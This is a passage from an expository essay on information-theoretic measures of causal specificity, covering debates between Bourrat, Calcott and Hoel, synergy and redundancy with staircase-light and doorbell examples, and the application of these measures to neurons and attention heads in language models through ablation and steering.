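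Range still affects the measure somewhat after dividing. A ten-position dial that slips to a random other position one time in ten has a normalised variation of 0.38, while a hundred-position dial that slips equally often has 0.29. The larger dial scores as closer to one-to-one because it loses a smaller share of its information to slips.

The two measures can still diverge widely, as they do for the genetic code. If each of the 61 coding triplets is equally likely to be chosen, the triplet carries 4.14 bits of mutual information about the amino acid, and the normalised variation is 0.30. The variation is above zero only because different triplets can code for the same amino acid. A gene with 300 triplets chosen this way has 300 times as much mutual information about its protein, but its normalised variation is still 0.30.

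Bourrat also used his measure to break the tie between DNA and polymerase in the simple cell, where polymerase is present half the time:

| Equally likely DNA sequences | Mutual information: DNA, polymerase | Normalised variation: DNA, polymerase |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 bit, 1 bit | 0.67, 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.5 bits, 1 bit | 0.63, 0.60 |
| 16 | 2 bits, 1 bit | 0.60, 0.67 |

With four sequences, polymerase is a more one-to-one cause than DNA. DNA has both kinds of mismatch, because a given sequence may yield its transcript or nothing, and "no RNA" may occur with any sequence. Polymerase has only one kind, because its presence does not determine which transcript the cell makes. That mismatch grows with the number of sequences, and DNA becomes the more one-to-one cause above about 9.4 sequences.

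As with mutual information, the result depends on the background. However many sequences there are, DNA's normalised variation can't fall below 0.5 in this table, because half the cells have no polymerase. If polymerase is present 90% of the time, then even with only four sequences DNA scores 0.27 and polymerase 0.79.

Like mutual information, Bourrat's measure doesn't capture what chemists mean by specificity. *Measuring Causal Invariance Formally* (Bourrat, 2021) illustrates one-to-one specificity with an enzyme that binds only one substrate (the molecule an enzyme acts on), and contrasts it with an enzyme that binds several. But if the less selective enzyme turns each substrate into a different product, substrates and products correspond one to one and the variation is zero. Recording only whether binding occurs doesn't solve the problem. The lock that opens for one key in 1,000 has a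 normalised variation of 0.999, and the badly made lock that opens for 500 has 0.90, so the less selective lock again scores as more specific.

### Triggers and instructions

In 1924 Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold transplanted a cluster of cells, later called the organizer, into a salamander embryo, which then grew a second head. Further experiments showed that the surrounding cells could already build a head and that the cluster only triggered them to do so, although biologists had at first supposed that it sent instructions. Biologists call such a trigger a permissive cause, as opposed to an instructive cause, which directs what gets built. A single protein can be a permissive cause by triggering the growth of a whole body part.

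Woodward had suggested that permissive causes are generally less specific than instructive ones. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, tested this idea and concluded that comparing two specificity scores is not enough. His example is an imaginary device called a Waddington box. A ball enters through one of two slots, bounces down through rows of pins and lands in one of four buckets. The slots stand for the presence or absence of the triggering substance, the buckets for the kinds of tissue that a cell might become, and the pins for the genes. Calcott simplified the rules for placing pins until 3,306,664 layouts remained, and computed where the ball would go in each. Four of them show the problem:

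| Layout of the pins | Where the ball lands | Mutual information between slot and bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | Any bucket, with different odds for each slot | 0.18 bits |
| One funnel | The same bucket from both slots | 0 |
| Two pairs of buckets | Bucket 1 or 2 from one slot, 3 or 4 from the other | 1 bit |
| Two funnels | Always bucket 2 from one slot, always 3 from the other | 1 bit |

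The layout with two funnels (the two-to-two mapping) and the layout with two pairs of buckets (the two-to-four mapping) score equally high, but only the first works like a reliable developmental switch. A low score doesn't mean that a cause is permissive either, since the evenly spaced pins score low only because they make the slots unreliable.

Calcott separates the cases with a property he calls precision. A cause is precise if its mutual information with the effect equals the entropy of the effect, I(E; Ĉ) = H(E), or equivalently if H(E | Ĉ) = 0. The two-funnel layout meets this condition because both quantities are 1 bit. The layout with two pairs doesn't, because the bucket has 2 bits of entropy but shares only 1 bit of mutual information with the slot. On Calcott's account, a permissive cause has few states but precisely controls an effect that could have taken more states than the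 cause can distinguish. This is possible only if background conditions have limited the states the effect can take, so one has to look to the background for an explanation.

In the box, the pins narrow the possible outcomes. Scoring each cause against the buckets gives the pins 0.26 bits and the slots 0.67, although there are over three million pin layouts and only two slots. Calcott calls this a competitive analysis and prefers a hierarchical one, which treats the whole mapping from slots to buckets as the effect of the pins. The layouts produce 5,683 different mappings, and the pins have about 8.2 bits of specificity for which mapping occurs. He therefore considers the pins the instructive cause.

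The same analysis works for a radio with eight stations. The dial has 3 bits of specificity for the station when the radio is on and none when it is off, and the switch controls which of these relationships holds. However, nothing about the radio makes the switch the background cause, because a listener can also tune first and then turn it on. Calcott finds a reason in biology, where the two causes vary on different timescales. The genes stay fixed while an embryo develops, and the triggering substance reaches only some cells. Differences in the genes arise over evolutionary time.

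This approach also changes what DNA is supposed to be specific for. The dispute over DNA and splicing was about protein sequences, whereas Calcott focuses on the stretches of DNA that regulate when and where a cell uses its genes. Mutations there can change how a cell responds to a signal without changing any protein.

The figure of 8.2 bits calls for some caution, because Calcott counts two mappings as different if any probability in them differs even slightly. It also can't be ranked against the slots' 0.67 bits, since the two scores concern different effects. Calcott wants to use the specificity of the pins to explain how the slots can act as a precise switch, not to rank the two.

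### Bourrat's objections

Calcott claimed that none of the properties Woodward describes captures precision. Bourrat objects that Woodward's one-to-one specificity includes it. Precision requires H(E | Ĉ), one of the two terms in the variation of information, to be zero. It does not require different causes to have different effects, so the coarse dial counts as perfectly precise.

In *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes*, Calcott accepts the connection but says he left out the other term on purpose, because a robust switch should let many starting conditions lead to the same few results and shouldn't be penalised for it. In *Being Precise about Precision and One-to-One Specificity*, Bourrat answers that the omitted term is zero in both of the layouts that Calcott could not separate by mutual information. The variation of information does separate them, at 1 bit for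 the two pairs and zero for the two funnels. Bourrat is right, but this doesn't show that Calcott needed the omitted term.

Bourrat argues that a competitive analysis can distinguish permissive from instructive causes, provided it uses both measures. A permissive cause has lower mutual information and higher normalised variation than the other causes of the same effect, and an instructive cause has the reverse. His example is the radio, which has the same mathematics as the simple cell if the switch corresponds to polymerase and the dial to DNA. With sixteen stations, the switch has lower mutual information and higher normalised variation than the dial, so it is permissive. With eight stations, the switch still has lower mutual information but is slightly more one-to-one, so neither label fits. Bourrat accepts that the distinction "loses its appeal" in such cases.

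Calcott replies that the radio example omits what biologists wanted to explain, which is how one simple signal could switch an embryo between two complicated outcomes. The radio's switch is reliable at every position of the dial. He also sees no reason to combine the measures. DNA has a huge range but is far from one-to-one, and both features matter for evolution, because the range supplies variation and the redundancy makes complex change possible. Bourrat answers that he never proposed a combined measure and said only that a full description should report both numbers.

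Bourrat and Calcott also disagree about what "permissive" and "instructive" mean. Bourrat links permissive causes with background conditions and instructive causes with triggers. In his example, from Scott Gilbert's developmental biology textbook, the signal from the optic vesicle (a part of the developing eye) that makes nearby tissue become a lens is instructive, and the material that supports the cells is permissive. Calcott points out that the organizer was a trigger but turned out to be permissive. Each may be right about the usage he has in mind, because Bourrat is comparing a signal with its surroundings and Calcott is comparing a signal with the genes that determine the response to it.

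However, Bourrat's test gives the wrong answer for Calcott's comparison. In the Waddington box, the slots have more mutual information with the buckets than the pins do. They are also closer to one-to-one, with a normalised variation of at most 0.71, compared with about 0.99 for the pins, because millions of pin layouts share only four buckets. Bourrat's test would therefore classify the slots as instructive and the pins as permissive. He regards the box as needlessly intricate and suggests adding a second dial to the radio, which would change what the first dial does. But the second dial could do badly on the test for the same reason as the pins, since the test averages over the settings of the first. The variation of information describes a single mapping better than precision alone does, but a hierarchical analysis is still necessary when one cause controls how another works.

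### Determinism, degeneracy and another use of "specificity"

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel splits mutual information into two parts that are similar but not identical to Bourrat's. He starts with effective information (EI), which researchers have also measured in neural networks. To calculate EI, one sets a system to each of its possible states equally often and records the state that follows. EI is the mutual information between the set state and the next state, so it is the specificity measure with INF weights, applied to a system's influence on its own next state.

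Its two parts are

determinism = 1 − H(E | Ĉ) / log₂ n,

degeneracy = 1 − H(E) / log₂ n.

Determinism is high when each state has a predictable successor. Degeneracy is high when a few successors account for most of the outcomes. Subtracting one from the other cancels the 1s, and multiplying by log₂ n gives

log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ) = EI.

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) has H(E | C) in its formula for degeneracy where H(E) should be. If H(E | C) is read as the usual conditional entropy, degeneracy equals determinism and EI is always zero. The problem is one of notation, because the text defines degeneracy by the entropy of the overall distribution of effects, and the next equation uses P(e | C) for the probability of an effect given the whole set of causes. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) gives the formula with H(E).

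Both papers define "specificity" as 1 − degeneracy, which equals H(E) / log₂ n. Some radios with four settings and four possible stations show how far this is from the other meanings of the word:

| Dial | Determinism | Hoel's "specificity" | EI | Normalised variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good: one station per setting | 1 | 1 | 2 bits | 0 |
| Coarse: two settings per station, two stations out of reach | 1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.5 |
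| Loose: two possible stations per setting | 0.5 | 1 | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| Stuck: always the same station | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Random: any station from any setting | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The random dial gives a listener no control, yet it has the highest possible "specificity" because all four stations come up equally often. Hoel's term measures only how evenly the effects are spread. It also isn't a rescaled version of Bourrat's H(Ĉ | E). On the loose dial, each station can come from two different settings, so H(Ĉ | E) is positive, but degeneracy is zero. Hoel never uses the term alone. He adds it to determinism and subtracts 1, which gives EI / log₂ n, and the random dial then scores zero.

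Hoel uses these quantities to argue that a coarse description of a system can have stronger causal relationships than a detailed one, which he calls causal emergence. Suppose a system has four states. Three of them each lead with equal probability to any of the three, and the fourth always leads back to itself. EI is 0.81 bits when each state is set equally often. Merging the three noisy states into one and again setting each state equally often raises EI to 1 bit. Merging alone can't raise mutual information, so the whole gain comes from setting the fourth state half the time instead of a quarter of the time.

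Hoel acknowledges that some critics object to the uniform weights, and in his 2025 theory he compares scales by determinism minus degeneracy instead of EI. In the example, that difference rises from 0.41 to 1. It would still rise to 0.81 if the merged states kept their old weights, because the information would stay at 0.81 bits while the maximum, log₂ n, fell from 2 bits to 1. Hoel's score can therefore rise when a description comes closer to its own maximum, even if it offers no more control in bits.

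### Proportionality

Woodward's notion of proportionality, which requires a description of a cause to leave out irrelevant detail, can be measured with the same entropies. Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz treat a description as most proportional when it keeps I(E; Ĉ) as high and H(Ĉ | E) as low as possible. Gebharter and Eronen measure proportionality as I(E; Ĉ) / H(E, Ĉ), which equals 1 minus Bourrat's normalised variation. They measure the specificity of a cause as I(E; Ĉ) / H(E), the share of uncertainty about the effect that setting the cause removes. Suppose a pigeon pecks at two shades of red and ignores two shades of blue, and all four shades are equally likely. Describing the cause as "red or blue" and listing the four shades both give 1 bit of mutual information and a specificity of 1, but the proportionality is 1 for "red or blue" and only 0.5 for the list. If the pigeon responded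 differently to each shade, the list would score 1 on both measures and "red or blue" would score 0.5 on both. Adding detail to the description of a cause never lowers specificity, but it lowers proportionality when the added detail makes no difference to the effect.

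## Causes that act together or back each other up

Most of these measures score one cause at a time, which can be misleading. For example, a staircase light may have a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and flipping either one always changes the light. If someone sets the top switch without knowing the position of the bottom one, which is equally likely to be up or down, the light comes on half the time whichever way they set it. The top switch therefore scores 0 bits, even though flipping it always changes the light.

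Causes can also back each other up. If either of two buttons can ring a doorbell, a working button appears to have no effect while someone is pressing the other.

### The staircase light and the doorbell

Let X and Z be the two light switches, with a separate fair coin setting each to 0 or 1. The light is on when the switches differ, which logicians write as Y = X XOR Z, for "exclusive or". On and off are equally likely, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Setting X leaves the light as uncertain as before, because it still depends on Z:

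I(Y; X̂) = 1 − 1 = 0.

Someone who knows Z can control the light completely by setting X, so X scores 1 bit once Z is known.

For the doorbell, let 1 mean that someone is pressing the button, so that Y = X OR Z. Three of the four combinations ring the bell, which gives H(Y) = 0.81 bits. Pressing X removes all the uncertainty. Leaving X unpressed leaves 1 bit, because the bell then depends on Z. The average is 0.5 bits, and

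I(Y; X̂) = 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31.

| | Light (XOR) | Doorbell (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| X alone | 0 | 0.31 bits |
| Z alone | 0 | 0.31 bits |
| X and Z together | 1 bit | 0.81 bits |
| X, for someone who knows Z | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |

The single scores don't add up to the joint score in either case. The two doorbell buttons' single scores total 0.62 bits, but their joint score is 0.81 bits. When an experimenter sets two causes independently, the sum of their single scores can be less than the joint score but never more, because knowing one cause can't lower the other's average score.

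One could split the 0.81 bits between the buttons by counting them one at a time. The first button counted gets 0.31 bits and the second gets the other 0.5. Averaging over both orders gives each button 0.41 bits, its Shapley value in game theory. These shares add up to the total, but the same method gives each light switch 0.5 bits, even though a switch gives complete control to someone who knows the other's position and none to someone who doesn't.

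The doorbell's 0.5 bits is also an average of 1 bit when Z is 0, where X completely controls the bell, and 0 bits when Z is 1, where the bell rings regardless of X. Geneticists face the same difficulty when two genes do the same job, since knocking out either one may change nothing even if losing both would kill the organism. In a language model, the prompt is part of the background that can determine whether changing a component makes any difference.

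Each switch scores exactly 0 because the coins are fair. If the bottom switch is up 90% of the time, the top switch scores 0.53 bits, because someone who sets it can usually predict the result. The bottom switch still scores 0 as long as a fair coin sets the top one. The two switches are wired identically, so their scores differ only because of how often each is up.

Lecture slides from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems use XOR to illustrate an "unfaithful" distribution, in which a cause and its effect are statistically independent. People who infer causes from data usually consider such cases unlikely, because the exact probabilities required would seldom arise by chance. But when experimenters measure specificity by setting every cause in a system to each of its states equally often, they deliberately create those exact probabilities.

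*Towards Definition of Higher Order Causality in Complex Systems* (2024) also starts from the XOR of two fair coins, and suggests representing causes with hypergraphs, diagrams in which one link can join several causes to an effect. This suits the staircase light, since the pair of switches has a score that neither switch has alone. But finding such groups can take a lot of work, because twenty causes form 190 pairs and more than a million groups of two or more.

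### Does every cause have some specificity?

Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz claim in *Comparing Causes* (2017) that causation is equivalent to non-zero specificity. The counterexample from Simoes and colleagues worked only against a version of the measure that starts from the undisturbed entropy of the effect. The staircase light is also a counterexample when specificity is measured by true mutual information. Each switch is a cause on Woodward's test, because flipping it while the other stays fixed changes the light, but each has a specificity of 0.

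The two counterexamples are closely related. In the one from Simoes and colleagues, Y is 1 exactly when X matches a third variable M, and M is 1 with probability 0.1. X has 0.53 bits of mutual information with Y. If M is instead equally likely to be 0 or 1, the example becomes the staircase light with "on" and "off" swapped, and the mutual information falls to zero.

A defender of the claim could say that X causes Y only if setting X changes the overall probabilities of Y, which is how Simoes and colleagues define a total causal effect. By that definition, the top switch has no effect on the light when the bottom one is random. This preserves the equivalence, but whether the top switch counts as a cause then depends on how often someone uses the bottom one.

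It is better to keep Woodward's test and change the measure. One can set Z as well as X and average X's score over the settings of Z:

I(Y; X̂ | Ẑ) = Σ p(z) I(Y; X̂ | do(Z = z)).

For the light, this gives 1 bit. However, the sum has to include the right variables. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Schamberg, Chapman and colleagues (2020) discuss a well-known example. A birth control pill may directly raise the risk of blood clots but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which can itself cause clots. If the two effects cancelled exactly, the pill would score 0, but holding pregnancy fixed would reveal the direct effect.

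Holding too many variables fixed can hide a cause. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) gives an example in which a source sends one bit directly to a receiver and another through a relay. Holding the relay fixed removes the second bit from the source's score, even though the source controls that bit. A test of whether X affects Y along a particular path should therefore hold fixed the causes of Y that lie off that path, but not the variables on it.

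A cause's measured influence also depends on whether one sets the other causes or merely observes them. Ay and Polani describe a system that works like a staircase light with a timer. The timer picks a switch position at random and moves both switches to it, so the light is always off. If someone only observes the bottom switch, the timer's setting has 0 bits of mutual information with the light. If someone holds the bottom switch in place, the timer controls the light through the top one, and the mutual information is 1 bit.

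With these changes, the claim of Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz becomes defensible: X causes Y along a path if and only if X has non-zero specificity for Y when one also sets the causes off that path. Every combination of settings must have some chance of occurring, since a backup that is always on would still hide X's effect. Applying the claim requires a diagram of which variables lie on which paths, so it can't replace prior causal knowledge.

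### Four measures and what they do with other causes

Ay and Polani call their measure information flow. It is the specificity formula with each value of X weighted by how often it occurs naturally:

I(X → Y) = Σ p(x) Σ p(y | do(x)) log₂ [p(y | do(x)) / Σ p(x′) p(y | do(x′))].

Ay and Polani compare measuring information flow to tracking water through a river by adding dye. Dye works because flows of water are additive, so a small disturbance shows where the rest of the water is going. Information flows are not additive, as the light and the doorbell show, so injecting noise into one part of a system and looking for it elsewhere may not reveal how much information normally passes between them. Ay and Polani instead calculate the flow from a causal model, and allow for "imposing" other variables, which means setting them by intervention.

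Records alone would not be enough. In another of their examples, restated here with wires, a controller sends the same random bit down two wires to one of two possible machines. One machine copies the first wire. The other copies the wires when they agree and produces a random bit when they don't. The wires always agree unless someone interferes, so both machines would copy the bit, and we could not tell them apart by observation alone.

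| Score for the first wire | What happens to the second wire | Copying machine | Agreement machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional mutual information, by observation | One observes it | 0 | 0 |
| Specificity | It keeps following the controller | 1 bit | 0.19 bits |
| Information flow, imposing the second wire | Someone sets it, independently of the first | 1 bit | 0.31 bits |
| Strength of the arrow from the first wire | It keeps its natural match with the first | 1 bit | 0.42 bits |

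The last row uses the arrow-cutting method from *Quantifying causal influences*. In the agreement machine, the output is certain whenever the wires match. Replacing the first wire with a random bit would make that output occur only three quarters of the time, so the measured influence is log₂(4/3), or 0.42 bits. Information flow also includes the combinations in which the wires disagree, which contribute only 0.21 bits each and lower the average to 0.31 bits.

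Schamberg and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for a cause that affects an outcome both directly and through a mediator. Arrow strength and information flow average the same quantity, but arrow strength weights each combination of cause and mediator by how often it occurs, while information flow weights the combinations as though cause and mediator were independent. Arrow strength is therefore better for describing a system as it runs, and information flow for describing what someone could do by setting both variables.

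Janzing and colleagues designed arrow strength to satisfy five postulates. One requires an arrow to be at least as strong as the conditional mutual information between the cause and the effect, given the effect's other direct causes. For the staircase light, this means that each switch's arrow has a strength of at least 1 bit. Another postulate is that if a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every arrow in the set. Schamberg and colleagues object that this makes the measure unsuitable for total effects. If the pill's two effects cancelled exactly, taking it would not change the risk of clots, but the arrows involved would still have non-zero strength as a set.

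### The effect of a single value

Schamberg and colleagues also object to averaging over the values of the cause. Winning the lottery changes how much people spend, but so few people win that the lottery has almost no mutual information with spending. They propose scoring each value of the cause separately:

D(p(Y | do(x)) ‖ Σ p(x′) p(Y | do(x′))).

D is relative entropy, the average number of extra bits needed to record Y when one expects the second distribution but the first is correct. The formula measures how much forcing X to take the value x changes the distribution of Y, compared with letting X vary as usual. For a cause and effect without confounders, this is the specific mutual information, and its average over the values of X is the information flow. In the doorbell example, pressing X scores 0.42 bits and leaving it unpressed scores 0.21, which average to 0.31.

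One can also split the same 0.31 bits by subtracting the bell's entropy after setting X from its overall entropy, which gives 0.81 bits for pressing and −0.19 for not pressing. Schamberg and colleagues reject this method because very different distributions can have the same entropy, as in the counterexample from Simoes and colleagues. If a value of X raises the chance of an event from its usual 20% to 80%, the difference in entropy is 0, but the relative entropy is 1.2 bits.

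Separate scores also help with causes that rarely act. In one example, a two-way control sets the output correctly 90% of the time unless a fault, which occurs one time in ten, makes the output random. On average, the fault scores only 0.06 bits given the control's setting, while the control scores 0.48 bits given whether the fault is present. But when the fault occurs, it scores just over half a bit and the control scores 0. An engineer who relied on the averages might overlook the fault, though it fully explains why the control sometimes has no effect.

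Schamberg and colleagues give a similar example for backups, in which several inhibitors can act on an outcome and each active one halves its probability. If each is active 1% of the time, an active inhibitor scores 2.8 bits when no other is active, 0.19 when one other is, and 0.07 when two others are. This decline fits the idea that active inhibitors share responsibility for the result. The 2.8-bit score needs careful reading because it would grow without limit if the inhibitors became rarer, even though each would still only halve the probability. It can exceed 1 bit, the maximum entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, because relative entropy becomes very large when an intervention makes an unlikely result common.

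### Why causal information gain can be negative

Simoes and colleagues' own measure, causal information gain, leaves the other causes alone, as specificity does. It differs only in starting from the undisturbed entropy of the effect:

causal information gain = H(Y) before anyone intervenes − H(Y | X̂).

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*, prove that causal information gain can be negative, which mutual information never is. Suppose something normally holds the doorbell's front button down, so the bell always rings and its entropy is 0. An experimenter then sets the front button by a coin toss, while a separate coin toss sets the back button. Whether the bell rings is now uncertain only when the front button is up, so the average uncertainty left after setting the front button is 0.5 bits, and the gain is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5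 bits.

In the same experiment, the experimenter added 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the bell by making the front button vary, so the bell's entropy is 0.81 bits during the coin tosses. Knowing the button's position removes only 0.31 of those bits, which is the mutual information between the button and the bell. The 2024 paper proves that the uncertainty left after one learns the cause's setting can't exceed the effect's entropy during the experiment, so the mutual information can't be negative.

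A negative gain means that randomly varying X makes Y harder to predict than leaving X alone. This could matter to someone who wants a system to stay predictable. But the gain is a misleading measure of control here, because the front button gives the experimenter some control over the bell.

Causal information gain also misses the effect of the light switches, because the light has 1 bit of entropy both before and after someone sets X. To account for other variables, Simoes and colleagues define a conditional causal entropy, which is the uncertainty left about the outcome after one sets X and then observes Z. For the light, it is zero. The order matters if X affects Z, because setting X may then change the observed value of Z.

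### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

A cause that scores low on its own may work only in combination, have a backup, or do very little. Some researchers try to distinguish these cases by splitting up the information that several variables carry about an outcome. *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components* (Martínez-Sánchez, Arranz and Lozano-Durán, 2024) defines three parts. Redundant information is available from any one of the variables. Unique information is available from one variable and from no other single variable. Synergistic information is available only from several variables together. If two variables are copies of each other and determine the outcome, all their information about it is redundant. If the outcome copies one of two independent variables, the information is unique, and if the outcome is their XOR, the information is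 synergistic.

With two variables, the parts have to satisfy three equations:

I(Y; X) = R + U(X)

I(Y; Z) = R + U(Z)

I(Y; X, Z) = R + U(X) + U(Z) + S.

Subtracting the first two from the third shows that the gap between the joint score and the sum of the single scores is S − R. For the staircase light, the gap is 1 bit, all of it synergy. For the doorbell, the gap is 0.19 bits, which could be 0.19 bits of synergy with no redundancy, or more synergy partly offset by redundancy.

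The equations have four unknowns, too many to determine R. If R is 0, each button has 0.31 bits of unique information and the pair has 0.19 bits of synergy. If R is 0.31, neither button has any unique information and the synergy is 0.5 bits. Values of R in between also satisfy the equations. Researchers need a separate definition of redundancy to choose a value, and they haven't agreed on a definition.

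There is a case for either extreme answer about the doorbell. The buttons follow independent coins, so neither contains any information about the other, which suggests that nothing is redundant. But each provides the same amount of information about the bell, and pressing either has the same result, so they could also be called fully redundant. Martínez-Sánchez and colleagues describe redundancy as variables containing "the same amount of information" about the outcome. If the outcome is simply a record of two independent coin tosses, each coin provides 1 bit about it. Taken literally, the description would count those bits as redundant even though they concern different coins.

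Their method also works from observations. They point out that interventions can be expensive or impossible, and may push a system out of its natural state. But redundancy in observations is poor evidence that one cause can back up another. In the records of the copying machine, the two wires always match, so each provides 1 bit about the output and together they provide the same 1 bit, all of it redundant. Yet the machine ignores the second wire, so that wire couldn't replace the first if the first broke.

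The method can also give wrong results when a common cause is unrecorded, because the parts must add up to the mutual information between the outcome and the recorded variables. If someone recorded only the barometer and the storms, the method would attribute all 0.17 bits to the barometer as unique causality. Researchers who can intervene can avoid this by setting the variables independently and decomposing the results of the experiment, but they still have to choose a definition of redundancy.

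## Defining specificity for a neuron, attention head or feature

A researcher can give a neural network the same prompt many times while changing only one component, and each run produces the exact probability of every possible next token, so nobody has to estimate those probabilities from repeated trials. Measuring a component's specificity takes six steps:

1. Choose the component and the position in the text at which to change it.
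2. Choose the values to set it to.
3. Give each value a probability, q(a), that does not depend on the prompt.
4. Choose the prompts.
5. Choose the outcome Y, such as the next token.
6. Run the model on each prompt once for every value, and compute a score from the resulting distributions.

For a prompt x, let p(y | x, do(a)) be the output distribution when the component has the value a, and let m(y | x) be the average of these distributions, weighted by q. The score is

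S(x) = Σ q(a) · KL(p(y | x, do(a)) ‖ m(y | x)).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, another name for relative entropy:

KL(p ‖ m) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y) / m(y)].

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. S(x) therefore measures how far the component's settings move the output away from its average across those settings.

This is the same quantity that biologists use for DNA. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of two logarithms, so S(x) splits into two sums. Averaging p(y | x, do(a)) over the settings gives m(y | x), which turns one sum into the entropy of the average distribution. The other is the average entropy that remains once the setting is known. So for each prompt

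S(x) = H(Y) − H(Y | Â) = I(Y; Â).

S(x) applies the biological measure to one component and one prompt. It is not an established tool in interpretability research, but closely related measures exist. *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (2020) measures effective information, the version of the measure with equal weights, for whole layers. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) uses the same weighted average of divergences to measure how much a noun's grammatical gender influences the adjectives people use with it, and also identifies this average as mutual information under intervention.

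*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) points out that a fixed prompt and a fixed intervention determine everything inside the network. The only uncertainty left in H(Y | Â) comes from sampling the next token from the output distribution. An unmodified run therefore also counts as a setting, since it gives the same output as setting the component to the value it already had. Steering fits the definition of an intervention better on a single prompt than across prompts. On a single prompt, adding 2 to an activation that would have been 3 is the same as setting it to 5, but across prompts adding 2 produces a different value each time.

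### A selector and a switch

Suppose that on some prompt the next token can only be one of four. Component A, a selector, has four settings. Each setting favors a different token, giving it a probability of 0.85 and the other three 0.05 each. Component B, a switch, has two settings. One makes token 1 certain and the other makes token 2 certain.

If all of A's settings are equally likely, the average distribution gives each token a probability of 0.25, so H(Y) is 2 bits. Each setting leaves

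0.85 × log₂(1/0.85) + 3 × 0.05 × log₂ 20 = 0.848 bits

of uncertainty, and A scores 2 − 0.848 = 1.15 bits. B removes all the uncertainty between two tokens and scores 1 bit.

| How often the components take their settings | Selector A | Switch B |
|---|---|---|
| All settings equally often | 1.15 bits | 1 bit |
| One setting 95% of the time, the others sharing the rest evenly | 0.16 bits | 0.29 bits |

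Ranking the components by their largest single effect would put B first, because changing B's setting moves all the probability from one token to another, while changing A's setting moves only 0.8 of it. When the settings are weighted equally, A scores higher because it can produce a larger number of distinct results. When both components spend nearly all their time at one setting, B scores higher, although neither component works any differently.

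The scores also depend on how the model picks its tokens. Many programs always take the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. A's settings then determine the token completely, so A scores 2 bits and B scores 1. Under the same rule, a component would score zero if it changed every probability considerably but never changed which token was most probable.

Causal information gain, which Simoes and colleagues calculate from the entropy without intervention, would be zero for both components. If A is normally at setting 1, the next token has 0.848 bits of entropy before and after every intervention on A. The next token is certain before and after every intervention on B, so its entropy doesn't change either.

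### Why ablation cannot score more than 1 bit

Mutual information is symmetric, so S(x) also equals H(Â) − H(Â | Y). It therefore can't exceed H(Â), the uncertainty about which setting the researcher used, which is at most log₂ n for n settings. An experiment that compares a working component with an ablated one has two settings, so S(x) is at most 1 bit. This holds even if ablation changes the probabilities of 100,000 tokens, because the output can at most distinguish between the two settings.

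When the two settings are equally likely, S(x) is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two output distributions. Several recent studies use this measure. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) computes it between a model's ordinary output and its output under an intervention, and averages it over the positions in a fixed text. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it instead of KL divergence, partly because it has a maximum, whereas KL divergence can grow without limit. The maximum is 1 bit, which equals ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

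A Jensen–Shannon score measures an attention head's specificity only if the two runs being compared differ only in that head's setting. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) instead compares a run containing patched attention heads with a reference run in which the model reasons step by step. A low score there means that the patch brought the output close to the reference.

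The ceiling matters more because ablation can also change how the components rank. Suppose that A starts at setting 1 and that ablating it leaves all four tokens equally likely. A then scores 0.28 bits in the comparison. If ablating B moves it from one setting to the other, B scores 1 bit. Ablation therefore ranks B above A, whereas testing all their settings ranks A first.

Testing only two settings can also miss an effect that occurs between or beyond them. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) intervened on individual neurons in Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter language model, while it translated English words into French. They chose the neurons from the 16 ranked most helpful by a linear approximation. The correct token's score did not rise linearly with the strength of the intervention, and some of the supposedly helpful neurons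 lowered it. If a neuron raises a token's probability at moderate strength and lowers it again at high strength, a test at zero and high strength could find no effect.

Drawing a few settings at random does not solve the problem, because it makes the score too low on average. If a researcher draws twice at random from A's four settings for each prompt and weights the draws equally, the score is 0 when both draws give the same setting, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0.62 bits otherwise. The average is 0.47 bits, less than half of A's true score.

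### Which activations to set

The three ways of weighting the states of a gene (INF, SAD and REL) all have counterparts for activations. INF gives every possible value the same weight. An activation can be any real number, so someone has to choose limits before this is possible. This is harder for an attention head, because its output is a list of numbers, with 128 or 256 in each of the heads that Ernst and colleagues studied. Trying every combination of ten values for each of 128 numbers would take 10¹²⁸ runs.

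For a single neuron or feature, the spacing of the activation values matters less than their limits. Once neighbouring activations give nearly the same distribution over next tokens, adding values between them hardly changes the specificity score. Because the next token comes from a fixed list, unlike the continuous effect of a sliding control, the score also can't exceed the logarithm of the number of tokens. That maximum is between 15 and 17.2 bits for the vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000 tokens in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*.

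The limits can make a useless component look important. Suppose that ten values within a neuron's normal range all produce the same token, and ten values far outside that range each produce a different meaningless token. With equal weights on the 20 values, the neuron scores 2.66 bits, more than twice A's score, although it makes no difference to what the model ordinarily does.

Extreme settings do damage real models. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that linguistic coherence scores averaged 49.3 under steering, compared with about 88 when the researchers asked for the same traits in the prompt. The steered models more often repeated themselves or wandered off the subject. An experiment may still need a wide range of settings to find where an effect begins or breaks down. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) adds up to 30 times the average displacement between two languages along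 one direction in the model's activations. Weighting every setting in that range equally would measure how much someone could do by pushing the model that hard, which is what INF is meant to measure.

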